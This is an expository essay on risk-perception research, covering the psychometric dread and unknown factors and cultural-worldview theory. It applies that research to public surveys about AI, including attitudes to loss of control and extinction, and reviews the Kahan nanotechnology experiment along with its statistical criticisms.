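In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to use the risks society already tolerates to infer how much risk it finds acceptable. As Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein recount in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, a paper from the early 1980s, Starr concluded that people accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities such as skiing than from involuntary hazards that bring the same benefit. His method assumes that society has already found roughly the right balance between risk and benefit.

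In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organization, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. Participants also rated each risk on nine qualities, such as whether people take it voluntarily, how new it is, how well science understands it, how much dread it evokes and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers.

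In this psychometric approach, researchers average all participants' ratings of each hazard and then run a factor analysis on the averages. Each hazard counts as one observation, as a respondent would in an ordinary survey. Hazards that people see as voluntary also tend to seem controllable and well known, so a few factors can summarize many qualities.

Studies have repeatedly found two factors, dread risk and unknown risk. Dread risk is high for hazards that seem frightening, uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal, unfair in whom they harm, and able to kill many people or harm future generations. Unknown risk is high for hazards that seem new, invisible, slow to show their effects, and poorly understood by science and by the people exposed. Some studies also find a third factor, the number of people exposed. The table shows where some hazards fell.

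| | Lower dread | Higher dread |
|---|---|---|
| Less known | Microwave ovens, contraceptives, water chlorination, antibiotics | Nuclear reactors, radioactive waste, DNA technology, orbiting satellites |
| Better known | Bicycles, cars, power mowers, recreational boating | Coal mining, nerve gas, dams, commercial aviation |

Dread influences what the public wants done about a hazard more than unknown risk does. Slovic and colleagues found that the higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. In *Perception of risk* (*Science*, 1987), Slovic argued that well-meant safety policies may fail if regulators don't understand how people judge risks.

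Experts' risk ratings closely followed estimates of how many people each hazard kills in a year. League members and students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 hazards, members of a business club ranked it eighth, and experts ranked it twentieth. When researchers asked laypeople to estimate annual deaths, their answers were fairly similar to the technical estimates, so their risk ratings didn't simply reflect ignorance of the death toll. They also counted things other than deaths as part of "risk".

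Experts and laypeople also rated the hazards' qualities similarly, so they could agree that nuclear power is dreadful and unfamiliar but still rank its risk 19 places apart.

### Where AI falls

The largest set of ratings of this kind is the Basel Risk Norms, which covers 1,004 possible sources of risk, including "artificial intelligence". Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) introduced it in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*. In total, 1,506 people rated how risky the items are, and another 2,360 rated them on the nine qualities.

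The nine qualities explained 82% of the variation in hazards' average riskiness ratings, but the usual two factors, dread and unknown risk, reappeared only partly. A single dimension close to dread accounted for most of the differences between hazards. The second dimension explained barely more than the third, fourth or fifth, and newness was related at least as strongly to the first dimension as to the second. With a list of hazards this long and varied, unknown risk may not be a separate dimension.

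The Basel ratings are also a weak guide to how people see AI now. Hussain and colleagues finished collecting them in October 2022, just before ChatGPT was released, and they studied the list as a whole rather than AI in particular. Participants saw only the words "artificial intelligence". One person might take them to mean a chess program, and another a machine that escapes human control.

A newer study specifies what it means by AI. In April 2025, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in IT, to rate seven digital threats on scales from 1 to 7. Their paper, *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives these averages:

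| Threat | Overall risk | Dread | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Online identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Theft of login credentials | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |

Generative AI was by far the least known of the seven threats, but it ranked fourth in dread and sixth in overall risk. Carbone and colleagues place it among hazards high in both dread and unknown risk. That is right for unknown risk but overstates its dread, which at 4.39 was almost exactly the average for the seven threats.

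The low risk rating is less surprising because the questionnaire defined generative AI as technology that produces text, images and video, with ChatGPT and Gemini among the examples. Participants were therefore rating a tool that most people use for harmless things alongside attacks such as malware and phishing. The ratings are weak evidence of how people view catastrophic AI risk, and because every item on the list was digital, they can't show whether people dread AI more or less than nuclear power.

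Views of AI vary greatly depending on the hazard. For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues surveyed 1,100 Germans about 71 things that AI might do or cause within ten years. Each participant rated 15 of them for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness and whether the development would be positive or negative. *Misalignments in AI Perception* (2024), by the same group, compares the answers with those of 119 academic AI experts. All scales run from −100 to +100, with 0 as neutral.

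| In ten years, AI... | Public: likelihood | Public: risk | Public: evaluation | Experts: likelihood | Experts: risk | Experts: evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 68 | 68 | −66 | 91 | 78 | −92 |
| decides on hiring, promotions and terminations | 25 | 58 | −46 | 55 | 56 | −22 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | 57 | −46 | −24 | 44 | −51 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | 42 | −43 | −76 | 31 | −81 |
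| carries out medical diagnoses | 47 | 21 | 16 | 79 | 5 | 61 |
| supports me as a helper in my tasks | 39 | 2 | 18 | 87 | −35 | 60 |

On average, the Germans rated loss of control slightly on the "will happen" side of the scale and the destruction of humanity slightly on the "will not happen" side. A survey that combines the two would not show this difference.

The experts thought both outcomes much less likely than the public did. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts expect AI disasters more than the public does, but it asked about much smaller disasters over a longer period, rather than the end of humanity within ten years. The German study recruited its experts largely through the researchers' own contacts and public email addresses, and only about 25 experts rated each scenario, so individual figures are rough.

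### Differences between hazards and between people

Each point on the psychometric map represents a hazard. The map shows that the average person finds nuclear power more dreadful than bicycles, which could be true even if everyone agreed. It doesn't show how people differ in their dread of AI.

Suppose that two tiny countries, each with four inhabitants, rate their dread of three hazards from 1 to 7.

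| Hazard | Ratings in country A | Ratings in country B | Mean in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1.5 |
| Commercial aviation | 3, 3, 4, 4 | 3, 3, 4, 4 | 3.5 |
| AI | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 3, 3, 7, 7 | 5.0 |

A psychometric map plots only the mean ratings for each hazard. AI would therefore appear in the same place for a country where everyone found it equally dreadful and for one split evenly between people who dreaded it more and people who dreaded it less, provided the means were the same. Finding AI among the dreadful and unfamiliar hazards is thus not evidence for or against the claim that attitudes divide into two camps.

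To learn about people, researchers have to compare individuals' ratings of the same hazard. Slovic and colleagues did this with ratings from 95 laypeople. The table shows how strongly various ratings correlated with perceived risk, first across the average ratings for 30 hazards and then across people.

| Rating | Across 30 hazards | Across people, mean for the 30 hazards | Across people, nuclear power |
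|---|---|---|---|
| Desire to reduce the risk | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Severity of consequences | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Dread | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Catastrophic potential | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.32 |

Dread explains 46% of the variance in perceived risk between hazards (0.68 squared), but typically only about 4% of the variance between people judging the same hazard. Even for nuclear power, about which Americans disagreed strongly, it explains only about 6%. Dread therefore predicts how risky the public will think a hazard is much better than it predicts how risky a particular person will think it is.

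The link between dread and perceived risk was stronger for AI in Italy, where people who found generative AI more dreadful also tended to rate it as riskier (a correlation of 0.47). Finding it unknown had practically no correlation with finding it risky (−0.05). Part of the difference from the American results is probably because the Italian dread score averages five questions, which cancels out some careless answers. People do seem to differ in how much they dread AI, and those differences are related to how risky they think it is, but whether people form camps depends on how the dread scores are distributed.

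Carbone and colleagues used cluster analysis to divide respondents into four groups, with names such as "Vigilant Realists" and "Anxious & Uncertain". The four scored only 0.10 on an index where 1 means perfectly separate groups and values near 0 mean heavy overlap. The groups also largely agreed about AI. All four rated it the least known of the seven threats, with averages between 4.1 and 4.8 on a seven-point scale, and their average dread of it ranged from 4.1 to 5.0.

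Experts and the public in Germany also mostly agreed on which uses of AI are better and which are worse, although experts were more positive about AI overall. The two groups' average evaluations of the 71 scenarios correlated at 0.86.

### Objections to the psychometric approach

The best-known objection is that averaging people's ratings makes the theory look much more powerful than it is. A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose hazards differ in how bad they seem to the average person, with a variance of 1. Each person's ratings of dread and of risk also deviate from the average, and these two deviations are unrelated, each with a variance of 4.

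Across all the individual ratings, dread and risk then correlate at 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, so one explains 4% of the variance in the other. If researchers average the ratings of 95 people, the variance of the deviations shrinks to 4/95, or about 0.04. The correlation rises to 0.96, and the explained variance to 92%. This increase comes entirely from averaging, and the correlation among people rating the same hazard is still zero.

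The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg made this objection for years and argued that the model explains individuals' views of risk much less well than its supporters implied. He also questioned whether dread causes people to see a hazard as risky or is just another way of saying that they do. In his work on environmental hazards such as nuclear waste, which Brauner and colleagues cite, attitudes and moral values influenced perceived risk more than cognitive factors did.

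Slovic and colleagues accepted early on that averaging throws away information about individuals, and gave their reason for doing it, which was to get a more stable picture of how hazards differ. They also gave three reasons why correlations between individuals may be too low:

- People make careless mistakes, which averaging removes.
- Some people avoid extreme numbers on a scale while others use them freely.
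- If everyone dreads nuclear power, dread can't explain why some people think it riskier than others do, even if dread is the reason that all of them think it risky.

The last problem should shrink in a more varied sample. Gardner and colleagues tested this on 367 people, including Sierra Club members, carwash attendants and nuclear engineers, and found many of the relationships that researchers had seen across hazards. Slovic and colleagues concluded only that individual data give the theory "modest support", which seems fair. The averages are sound evidence about why the public treats nuclear power differently from cars, but they don't show why one person fears AI and another doesn't.

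Another objection is that participants can only rate the qualities researchers ask about. When Earle and Lindell asked open questions about industrial facilities, nobody mentioned future generations, although people express concern about them when a questionnaire includes them. This poses a difficulty for arguments about AI and extinction, which often stress the loss of future generations. A list can also leave out something important. Hussain and colleagues explained 82% of the variance in average riskiness with the nine qualities, and 91% after adding a computer model of which words people associate with each other. Much of what the nine qualities missed was related to emotion and to how common or familiar a word is.

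People may also judge a hazard by what it resembles rather than by its qualities. Johnson and Tversky found that people saw homicide as similar to war and terrorism, although its ratings on the usual qualities were very different from theirs. They speculated that the resemblance between nuclear power and nuclear weapons caused much of the opposition to reactors. If so, the 2023 statement that grouped AI with pandemics and nuclear war may have affected how people see AI simply by making the comparison.

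Douglas and Wildavsky raised a more basic objection, that the approach ignores the social processes that determine which dangers a society fears. In their view, what people worry about depends on their cultural worldviews. Slovic and colleagues replied that research on how people think about risk is useful for policy even though it can't settle every question. The two accounts mostly explain different things. The qualities of hazards can explain why AI worries people more than bicycles do, while worldviews might explain why AI worries some people more than others.

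### Does likelihood matter?

In the German survey, Brauner and colleagues found that how risky and how useful a scenario seemed together explained 96% of the variance in average evaluations between scenarios. When a scenario's risk rating rises by one standard deviation and its benefit rating stays the same, its evaluation falls by about half a standard deviation (a standardized weight of −0.504). The weight for benefit was larger, at +0.710. How likely people thought a scenario was had no significant relation to how they evaluated it.

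The 96% comes from averages over about 230 people per scenario, so it overstates how predictable individuals are. When Brauner and colleagues instead compared people, using each person's average over 15 scenarios, risk and benefit explained 82% of the variance among the public and 55% among the experts. Benefits weighed about twice as much as risks for the public and about three times as much for experts.

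People in two smaller convenience samples, one in Germany and one in China, rated the same 71 scenarios. The 60 people in China gave risks and benefits almost equal weight (−0.46 and +0.48), while the 52 in Germany gave benefits about twice the weight of risks (−0.34 and +0.72). The German participants were still more cautious, because they saw more risk and less benefit in the scenarios, not because they gave risk more weight.

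If people really ignore likelihood when they judge AI, they will be as alarmed by a 0.12% chance of catastrophe as by a 20% chance, the median estimates of the two groups at the end of the 2023 debate between forecasters. A survey of dread could then show agreement between people who disagree sharply about how likely the catastrophe is, and evidence that cut the risk from 20% to 0.12% would not make them less worried.

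Experience helps correct such mistakes about ordinary hazards, because people can see that planes rarely crash, but nobody can learn how likely human extinction is by counting past cases. Ignoring the probability is also less foolish when experts' estimates differ this much. Slovic and colleagues point out that laypeople are sometimes more alert than scientists to gaps in scientific knowledge.

But the German results are weak evidence that people ignore likelihood, because the survey asked participants how they would regard each development "should it come true". Participants who followed that instruction would leave likelihood out of their answers, however much it affects their worry.

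The lack of correlation would prove little even without that wording, because the list mixes good and bad developments. For example, a survey might list four developments, two worth +10 if they happen and two worth −10. In each pair, one has an 80% chance of happening and the other 20%. Someone who weighs every outcome by its probability will score the good ones +8 and +2 and the bad ones −8 and −2. The two likely developments average zero, and so do the two unlikely ones, so likelihood and evaluation are uncorrelated even though this person takes full account of likelihood. A fair test would check whether greater likelihood makes good developments look better and bad ones look worse.

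One odd result suggests that the public does take likelihood into account. Germans rated AI destroying humanity as less of a personal risk (42) than AI making decisions about hiring (58), even though the first would do them far more harm. The simplest explanation is that many of them didn't expect it to happen. They may instead have answered quickly and without much thought, a possibility Brauner and colleagues acknowledge for the survey in general. The best test would be to describe the same catastrophe to everyone, give randomly chosen groups different probabilities for it, and see whether their worry differs.

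### What happens as AI becomes familiar

AI's high score for unknown risk should fall as people get used to the technology, but its dread score may not. Commercial aviation, dams and coal mining all scored high on dread even though they were well known when people rated them. If AI becomes familiar, people could dread it as much as those hazards, or less, as they do cars and bicycles.

In the German survey, people with higher "AI readiness", a questionnaire measure of how well people think they understand AI and can work with it, saw somewhat less risk in AI (a correlation of −0.18). The link with perceived benefit was stronger, at +0.27. Familiarity seems to make people more aware of AI's benefits without making them much less aware of its dangers, though people who like AI are also more likely to learn about it. Age, gender, readiness for technology and AI readiness together explained only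 6% of the differences in perceived risk.

However, a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues, which Brauner and colleagues cite, found that people who knew more about ChatGPT saw *more* risk in AI. In Italy, the group with the most cybersecurity expertise gave generative AI the lowest rating of the four groups for being unknown (4.07), but dreaded it more (4.67) than the least expert group did (4.10). Cybersecurity expertise is not the same as regular use of AI, but at least in this sample, more expertise did not go with less dread.

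Surveys over time don't show familiarity reducing worry about AI either. ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and quickly gave a huge number of people their first knowing experience of AI, yet concern in Pew's surveys of Americans jumped over the following year and has hardly changed since. These surveys can't isolate the effect of familiarity, because the 2023 warnings about extinction may have raised concern while familiarity lowered it. But if using AI strongly reduced worry, concern should have fallen by now, after several years of use.

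Using a chatbot every day also gives people experience of only one kind of AI hazard. Someone can learn how often ChatGPT makes mistakes and still have no idea what losing control of a much more capable system would be like. Chatbots may therefore come to seem ordinary while loss of control still seems dreadful and unknown. To test this, researchers could ask frequent and infrequent users to rate chatbots and loss of control separately, and survey the same people every year.

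Unknown risk also affects how people react to accidents. Slovic and colleagues asked 78 students how far an accident that killed one or two people would serve as a warning that similar or worse accidents might follow. The answers correlated at 0.58 with a hazard's dread and at 0.71 with how unknown it was, and the two together predicted the answers with a correlation of 0.92. People learn nothing new about buses when one skids on ice, but a small accident with a poorly understood technology may mean that nobody has it under control.

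On this account, minor AI accidents should cause less alarm as AI becomes better known. But an accident can make a familiar technology seem unknown again. Americans had lived with commercial nuclear power for two decades when a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. The accident killed nobody at the time, but it led to stricter regulation, higher construction costs and reduced operation of reactors around the world.

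## Cultural worldviews and views of AI

An accident like the one at Three Mile Island alarms some people and leaves others unmoved. According to cultural theory, much of that difference comes from cultural worldviews, which are general preferences about how society should be ordered. If worldviews strongly affect views of AI, a mild disagreement about AI could grow into a conflict between groups that already oppose each other on guns and climate change.

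### From cultural theory to a questionnaire

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky set out the theory in their 1982 book *Risk and Culture*. They thought that people in a society face more dangers than they can worry about, and single out the ones that threaten the way of life they favour. They compared ways of life on two dimensions. "Group" is the weight people give to the community over the individual, and "grid" is how far rank and rules govern what each person may do.

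Combining the two gives four outlooks. Livingston (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Aversion in Public Policy*, suggests what each might mean for AI:

- Hierarchists (high group, high grid) value order and authority, and may welcome AI as a way to maintain them.
- Egalitarians (high group, low grid) may fear that AI will widen social inequalities.
- Individualists (low group, low grid) may embrace AI as a tool for their own use.
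- Fatalists (low group, high grid) feel powerless and may be resigned to whatever AI brings.

This form of the theory does not predict two camps. Livingston asked 834 Americans how well a description of each outlook fitted them. 25% rated the individualist description highest, 22% the egalitarian, 18% the hierarchist and 14% the fatalist. The remaining fifth or so had no single highest rating.

Most of the research on technology uses a survey version by the legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues. It replaces the four types with two scales, one from individualism to communitarianism and the other from hierarchy to egalitarianism. Respondents rate how much they agree with statements about society and government. On the first scale, a typical individualist statement is that the government interferes far too much in people's everyday lives, and a communitarian one is that the government sometimes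 needs to make laws that keep people from hurting themselves. On the second, a hierarchical statement is that the country has gone too far in pushing equal rights, and an egalitarian one is that society would be better off if wealth were more equal.

Kahan and Rejeski (2009), in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*, explain that individualists tend to doubt that a technology is dangerous because they admire commerce and industry, and accepting the danger would justify restricting both. They also expect egalitarians, who blame commerce and industry for inequality, to find it easy to believe that both harm health and the environment too. According to *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, people with hierarchical values tend to side with the individualists because they take warnings about environmental risk as an attack on social elites.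 Hierarchical individualists should therefore be the most sceptical about industrial dangers, and egalitarian communitarians the most worried.

Evidence for this account includes research on the "white male effect", the tendency of white men to be less concerned about technological and environmental risks than women and minorities are. The research, cited in Kahan and Rejeski's report, traces the difference to a fairly small subset of white men with strongly hierarchical and individualistic views.

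### Identity-protective cognition

Kahan's explanation for these patterns is identity-protective cognition, the tendency to accept or reject evidence according to what one's own group believes. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People belong to groups with shared values, and they care about their standing in those groups.
2. Some factual claims about danger reflect badly on something a group values, such as free markets.
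3. An individual loses little by being wrong about such a danger, since one person's opinion hardly affects what happens, but may lose friends by disagreeing with the group.
4. People therefore give more credit to evidence and experts that support their group's position, mostly without noticing.
5. As a result, groups with different values can move apart after reading the same information.

Experiments suggest that people trust experts who seem to share their values. In a study that Kahan and Rejeski describe, participants read arguments about nanotechnology from fictional experts. They tended to adopt the view of the expert whose values resembled their own, whichever side that expert took. In another study, a text that emphasized consumer goods led individualists to see more benefit in nanotechnology, and egalitarians and communitarians to see more risk. The pattern reversed when the text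 emphasized pollution monitoring.

These results fit the argument, but they don't show that participants were protecting their identity. Someone with no time to study nanotechnology might reasonably trust a person with similar values, who is more likely to care about the same consequences. Participants would give the same answers whether they were being loyal or using this shortcut.

The cultural-worldview explanation assumes that people face social penalties for disagreeing with their peers, which is doubtful for catastrophic AI risk. In mid-2026 only 6% of American voters named AI as one of their two top issues, so few are likely to have risked a friendship over their opinion about extinction. The penalties are probably greater among AI researchers, whose colleagues and funders often have strong views on the subject. They could increase for everyone else if AI becomes a regular topic of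 political argument.

### Individualists and egalitarians both favoured AI

The main evidence on worldviews and AI comes from O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* In spring 2021 they surveyed 3,524 American adults online, using quotas to match the census on age, gender, ethnicity and region. They also surveyed 425 computing students who had just taken a graduate AI course at Georgia Tech. Most of the students already had technical jobs, though only about 12% worked directly in AI.

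Besides individualism and egalitarianism, the researchers measured general risk aversion and "techno-skepticism", using statements such as "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable". They then asked respondents whether AI would benefit them and society, whether people should use it and manage it carefully, and whether the government should regulate it.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that individualism predicted more support for using AI, as it does for many technologies. Egalitarianism also predicted more support, contrary to the usual pattern, as did risk aversion. Techno-skepticism predicted less. They suggest that egalitarians may see automated decisions as a check on unfair human hierarchies, a view that would contrast sharply with AI developers' growing recognition that automated systems can also be biased.

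The result for egalitarians may also partly reflect how the researchers measured worldviews. Kahan's scales include statements that point in opposite directions, so someone who agrees with all of them scores in the middle. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found in two small pilot surveys that a short version of these scales was unreliable, and they kept only statements pointing one way. A person who tends to agree with survey statements would then score high on both egalitarianism and individualism, and might also agree that people should use AI.

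A habit of agreeing with survey statements could make egalitarianism and support for AI correlate even if they are unrelated. If the habit adds to both scores, and its variance is a quarter of that of people's real opinions, the scores will correlate at 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. There is a hint of a similar effect in the data. Individualism and egalitarianism were much less opposed among the public than among the students, and most of that difference disappeared when the researchers removed inattentive respondents. But removing them barely changed the main results, so careless answers are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

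The students were less individualistic, more egalitarian and much keener on AI than the public. But the two samples supported government regulation equally, and values generally affected support for AI in the same direction in both.

Weapons were an exception. Egalitarians among the public were more supportive of AI weapons, but those among the students were less supportive. Respondents had read that such weapons could keep service members out of danger but might lead to a reckless arms race. Of the six uses of AI in the survey, weapons are the closest to catastrophic risk.

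### Why values seemed to matter for regulation but not for use

To see how much the four values contributed, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues compared their full statistical model with one in which the values had no effect on opinions about AI. They also tried a version in which perceived benefit had no effect on support for use, management or regulation. The table gives the share of the variance in each opinion that each model explained.

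| Opinion | Full model | No effect of values | No effect of perceived benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI benefits me | 0.274 | 0.134 | 0.552 |
| AI benefits society | 0.262 | 0.110 | 0.544 |
| People should use AI | 0.470 | 0.461 | 0.774 |
| AI needs careful management | 0.235 | 0.090 | 0.220 |
| Government should regulate AI | 0.201 | 0.084 | 0.190 |

Without the values, the model explained about half as much of the variance in perceived personal benefit and less than half as much of the variance in views on regulation. It explained almost as much of the variance in support for use as before. Values may still matter a good deal to whether people want AI used, because a model can give this result even when they do.

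Suppose distrust of technology correlates at −0.5 with perceived benefit, perceived benefit correlates at 0.7 with support for use, and distrust affects support only by lowering perceived benefit. Distrust then correlates at −0.35 with support. If a researcher deletes distrust from the model, the explained variance in perceived benefit falls from 0.25 to zero, but the explained variance in support stays at 0.49 (0.7 squared) because perceived benefit is still in the model and already reflects people's distrust. Support for regulation depends little on perceived benefit, so if the researcher deletes values such as distrust, no remaining variable in the model accounts for their effect.

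The last column of the table is a reason not to take these numbers too literally. In ordinary regression, dropping a predictor can never raise the explained variance, but here it rose from 0.470 to 0.774 for support for use. The software re-estimates the whole model each time, including the unseen scores for people's values, and it probably adjusted those scores to account for the close link between seeing a benefit and wanting AI used. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also urge caution about the explained variance in support for use. The figures for management and regulation barely change in that column and are probably more reliable.

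Even those figures overstate the role of worldviews in Douglas and Wildavsky's sense. Two of the four values are risk aversion and techno-skepticism, and calling technology in general "dangerous and unmanageable" is already close to giving an opinion of AI. Individualism also overlaps with the question about regulation, since it measures dislike of government interference. That overlap can't fully explain the results, because the values mattered at least as much for "careful management", which doesn't mention the government.

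The survey has other limits as evidence about catastrophic risk. It took place a year and a half before the release of ChatGPT. It asked about benefits, use and regulation, so an egalitarian who favoured AI in medicine may still have feared that humans would lose control of it. The model also assumes that values shape views of AI and never the reverse. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues point out that a model with different causal paths could fit the data equally well. They defend their assumption by arguing that AI was too minor a public issue to change anyone's basic values. That was reasonable in 2021, but today someone who loses a job to AI might well become less individualistic.

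### The missing study of extinction

No study since 2023 appears to have related worldview scales to worry about human extinction or loss of control. Livingston's dissertation comes closest, but its subject is aversion to AI in public policy, such as an algorithm that identifies prisoners who may be eligible for parole. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, describes research that links beliefs about the end of the world to people's responses to AI and climate change. Worldview scales measure preferences about how to order society, which differ from the expectation that a religious prophecy will come true, though the two may go together. Rafe and colleagues interpret their four classes of concern about AI as a sign of underlying worldviews, but they didn't use a worldview scale.

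Wilczek, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Eder (2025), in *Government regulation or industry self-regulation of AI?*, combined a 2019 survey of 7,855 people in ten European countries with an index of each country's cultural discomfort with uncertainty. People in countries with more discomfort were more likely to worry that there would be nobody to complain to when AI goes wrong. With only ten countries, it is hard to separate this trait from other differences between them. None of the survey questions were about catastrophe.

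Theory can't fill the gap, because it supports opposite predictions. An individualist might dismiss warnings about extinction because they invite regulation of a successful industry, or take them seriously because a machine beyond human control would end individual freedom. An egalitarian might believe the warnings because they count against powerful companies, or suspect the companies of using them as advertising. In a September 2026 poll, 26% of Americans thought the warnings from AI leaders were marketing. People with hierarchical values tend to defend elites accused of causing danger, but here some of the elite are making the accusation. Unless researchers commit to one set of predictions before they collect data, they could interpret almost any result as confirming the theory.

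### The nanotechnology experiment

In December 2006, Kahan and four colleagues used nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, to test what happens when people first learn about an unfamiliar technology. They reported the study in the journal article *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009). An earlier working paper, *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2008), gives the details.

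Polls at the time showed that the few people who knew about nanotechnology liked it. In Braman and colleagues' data, 81% of those familiar with it thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of everyone else. Some researchers concluded that the public would come to like nanotechnology as more people learned about it. But people who knew about it were also less worried about private gun ownership, mad cow disease and pornography. Learning about nanotechnology is very unlikely to have made them less worried about guns, so some outlook probably made them both relaxed about risk and inclined to read about new technology.

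In the experiment, 1,862 American adults from an online panel responded to 12 statements on hierarchy and 18 on individualism. The researchers classed those above the sample's median on the hierarchy scale as hierarchs and those below it as egalitarians. They used the individualism scale in the same way to separate individualists from communitarians. About 1,500 participants then read only a short, neutral definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph on its possible benefits, including better treatments for disease and cheaper energy, and one on its possible risks, including harm to people who inhale the particles.

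Everyone then chose one of four answers, from "risks greatly outweigh benefits" (1) to "benefits greatly outweigh risks" (4). Braman and colleagues compared separate groups, rather than questioning the same people before and after, because participants might otherwise have changed their answers to seem open-minded.

| Participants | Definition only | Definition plus benefits and risks | Difference |
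|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 | +0.04 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 | −0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |
| White participants | 2.67 | 2.76 | +0.09 |
| Black participants | 2.32 | 2.02 | −0.30 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |

The information did not change average opinion, but people with different values moved in opposite directions. Among those who read only the definition, hierarchical individualists were slightly less favourable to nanotechnology than egalitarian communitarians, by 0.08 points. Among those who read about benefits and risks, hierarchical individualists were more favourable by 0.24 points.

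The groups moved apart, which Braman and colleagues call polarization, but the gap between them was small, at 0.24 on a four-point scale. If answers within each group had a standard deviation of about 0.9, which is plausible for such a question, the two groups' opinions would still overlap by about 90%. Both averages also stayed above the neutral point of 2.5, so even the egalitarian communitarians leaned slightly toward seeing more benefit than risk.

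The result also fits only half of the prediction. The theory says that hierarchical values should make people discount technological risks, but both communitarian groups became less favourable by the same amount. Individualism seems to explain most of the difference between the groups. The statistical evidence for an effect of hierarchy was also weaker, since the difference between hierarchs and egalitarians was significant only at the 10% level, in a test that counted only movement in the expected direction. All of these estimates are rough because the 350 informed participants were divided among four types, with fewer than 90 in each on average.

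### AI now and nanotechnology then

In 2006, 81% of participants had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, so two paragraphs could add a lot to what they knew. Two paragraphs about AI would probably add much less now, because more than a billion people use it and the public has heard years of arguments about its benefits and dangers.

Losing control of a highly capable AI system may resemble nanotechnology more closely. Nobody has direct experience of it, and few people have had reason to work out a position. If Kahan is right, many Americans could still react to detailed arguments about it according to their values. But people already have opinions about AI companies, chatbots and science fiction, and these may affect their reactions more than their preferences about equality or government do.

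According to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Survey Finds Emotional Reactions to Nanotechnology*, John Gastil, one of the researchers, thought that opinion on nanotechnology might divide along the same lines as opinion on nuclear power or climate change once the technology became better known. Kahan and Rejeski also saw a danger of this but stressed that it wasn't inevitable. Companies later used nanotechnology in sunscreens, clothing and computer chips, and it didn't become a major source of political conflict.

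The experiment's findings about how people react to information can be correct even though the feared division never came. Outside the experiment, most people never read two balanced paragraphs about nanotechnology, and no prominent politician or movement made it a cause. People who are ready to divide over a technology may not do so for decades if nobody gives them a reason. AI is harder to ignore because it affects many people's jobs and is already a subject of legislation and election campaigns.

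### Criticisms and replies

Critics often argue that worldviews explain little about individuals. *Cultural worldviews and environmental risk perceptions* (Xue, Hine and colleagues, 2014) is a meta-analysis of many earlier studies. Effects in this field are generally modest. If individualism and worry about a technology correlate at −0.2, for example, individualism accounts for 4% of the variance in worry. If both follow a bell curve, 56% of people who are more individualistic than the median will be less worried than the median, only slightly more than the 50% expected if the two were unrelated.

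Defenders can reply that survey answers contain a lot of random error, which weakens every correlation. Braman and colleagues' hierarchy scale had a reliability of 0.81, where 1 would mean no random error. If a single question about risk has a reliability of 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.2 corresponds to a true one of 0.2/√(0.81 × 0.5), or about 0.31. Hierarchy would then account for about 10% of the variance in perceived risk instead of 4%, which still leaves most of the disagreement unexplained.

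Defenders of worldview research can also point out that the alternatives are often no better. In Clearer Thinking's survey of worries about AI, twelve personal traits together explained only 8% of the variance in concern. This is a fair defence of worldviews as a research tool, but it doesn't support the idea that they divide the public into camps, which would require much stronger effects.

Another problem is that scales from the United States are less reliable and predict less well in other countries, as Lord (2018) notes in *Cultural Worldviews and Risk Perceptions*. This is unsurprising, since a statement about whether the government interferes too much means something different where most people take public healthcare for granted. In *Cultural worldviews and climate change*, Xue, Hine and colleagues gave 515 residents of Beijing statements from Kahan's scales and an older questionnaire.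 The answers formed four dimensions instead of Kahan's two.

One response is to write new statements for each country, as Lord did for the United Kingdom. After interviews and a pilot survey, Lord gave the remaining statements to a nationally representative sample of 1,533 people and kept nine on hierarchy and six on individualism. People's scores on these statements broadly predicted their views of various risks in the expected directions. So the problem may lie more in the American wording than in the theory, at least for a country as similar to the United States as Britain.

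*Individualism-Collectivism and Risk Perception Around the World* also provides some evidence that individualism is linked to lower risk perception, on a much larger scale, with data from 150,000 people in 142 countries. People in more individualistic countries perceived less risk in daily life, even after the researchers controlled for personal experience of harm. But this is a comparison between countries, and the pattern within each country could differ. The risks were also ordinary ones, very different from human extinction.

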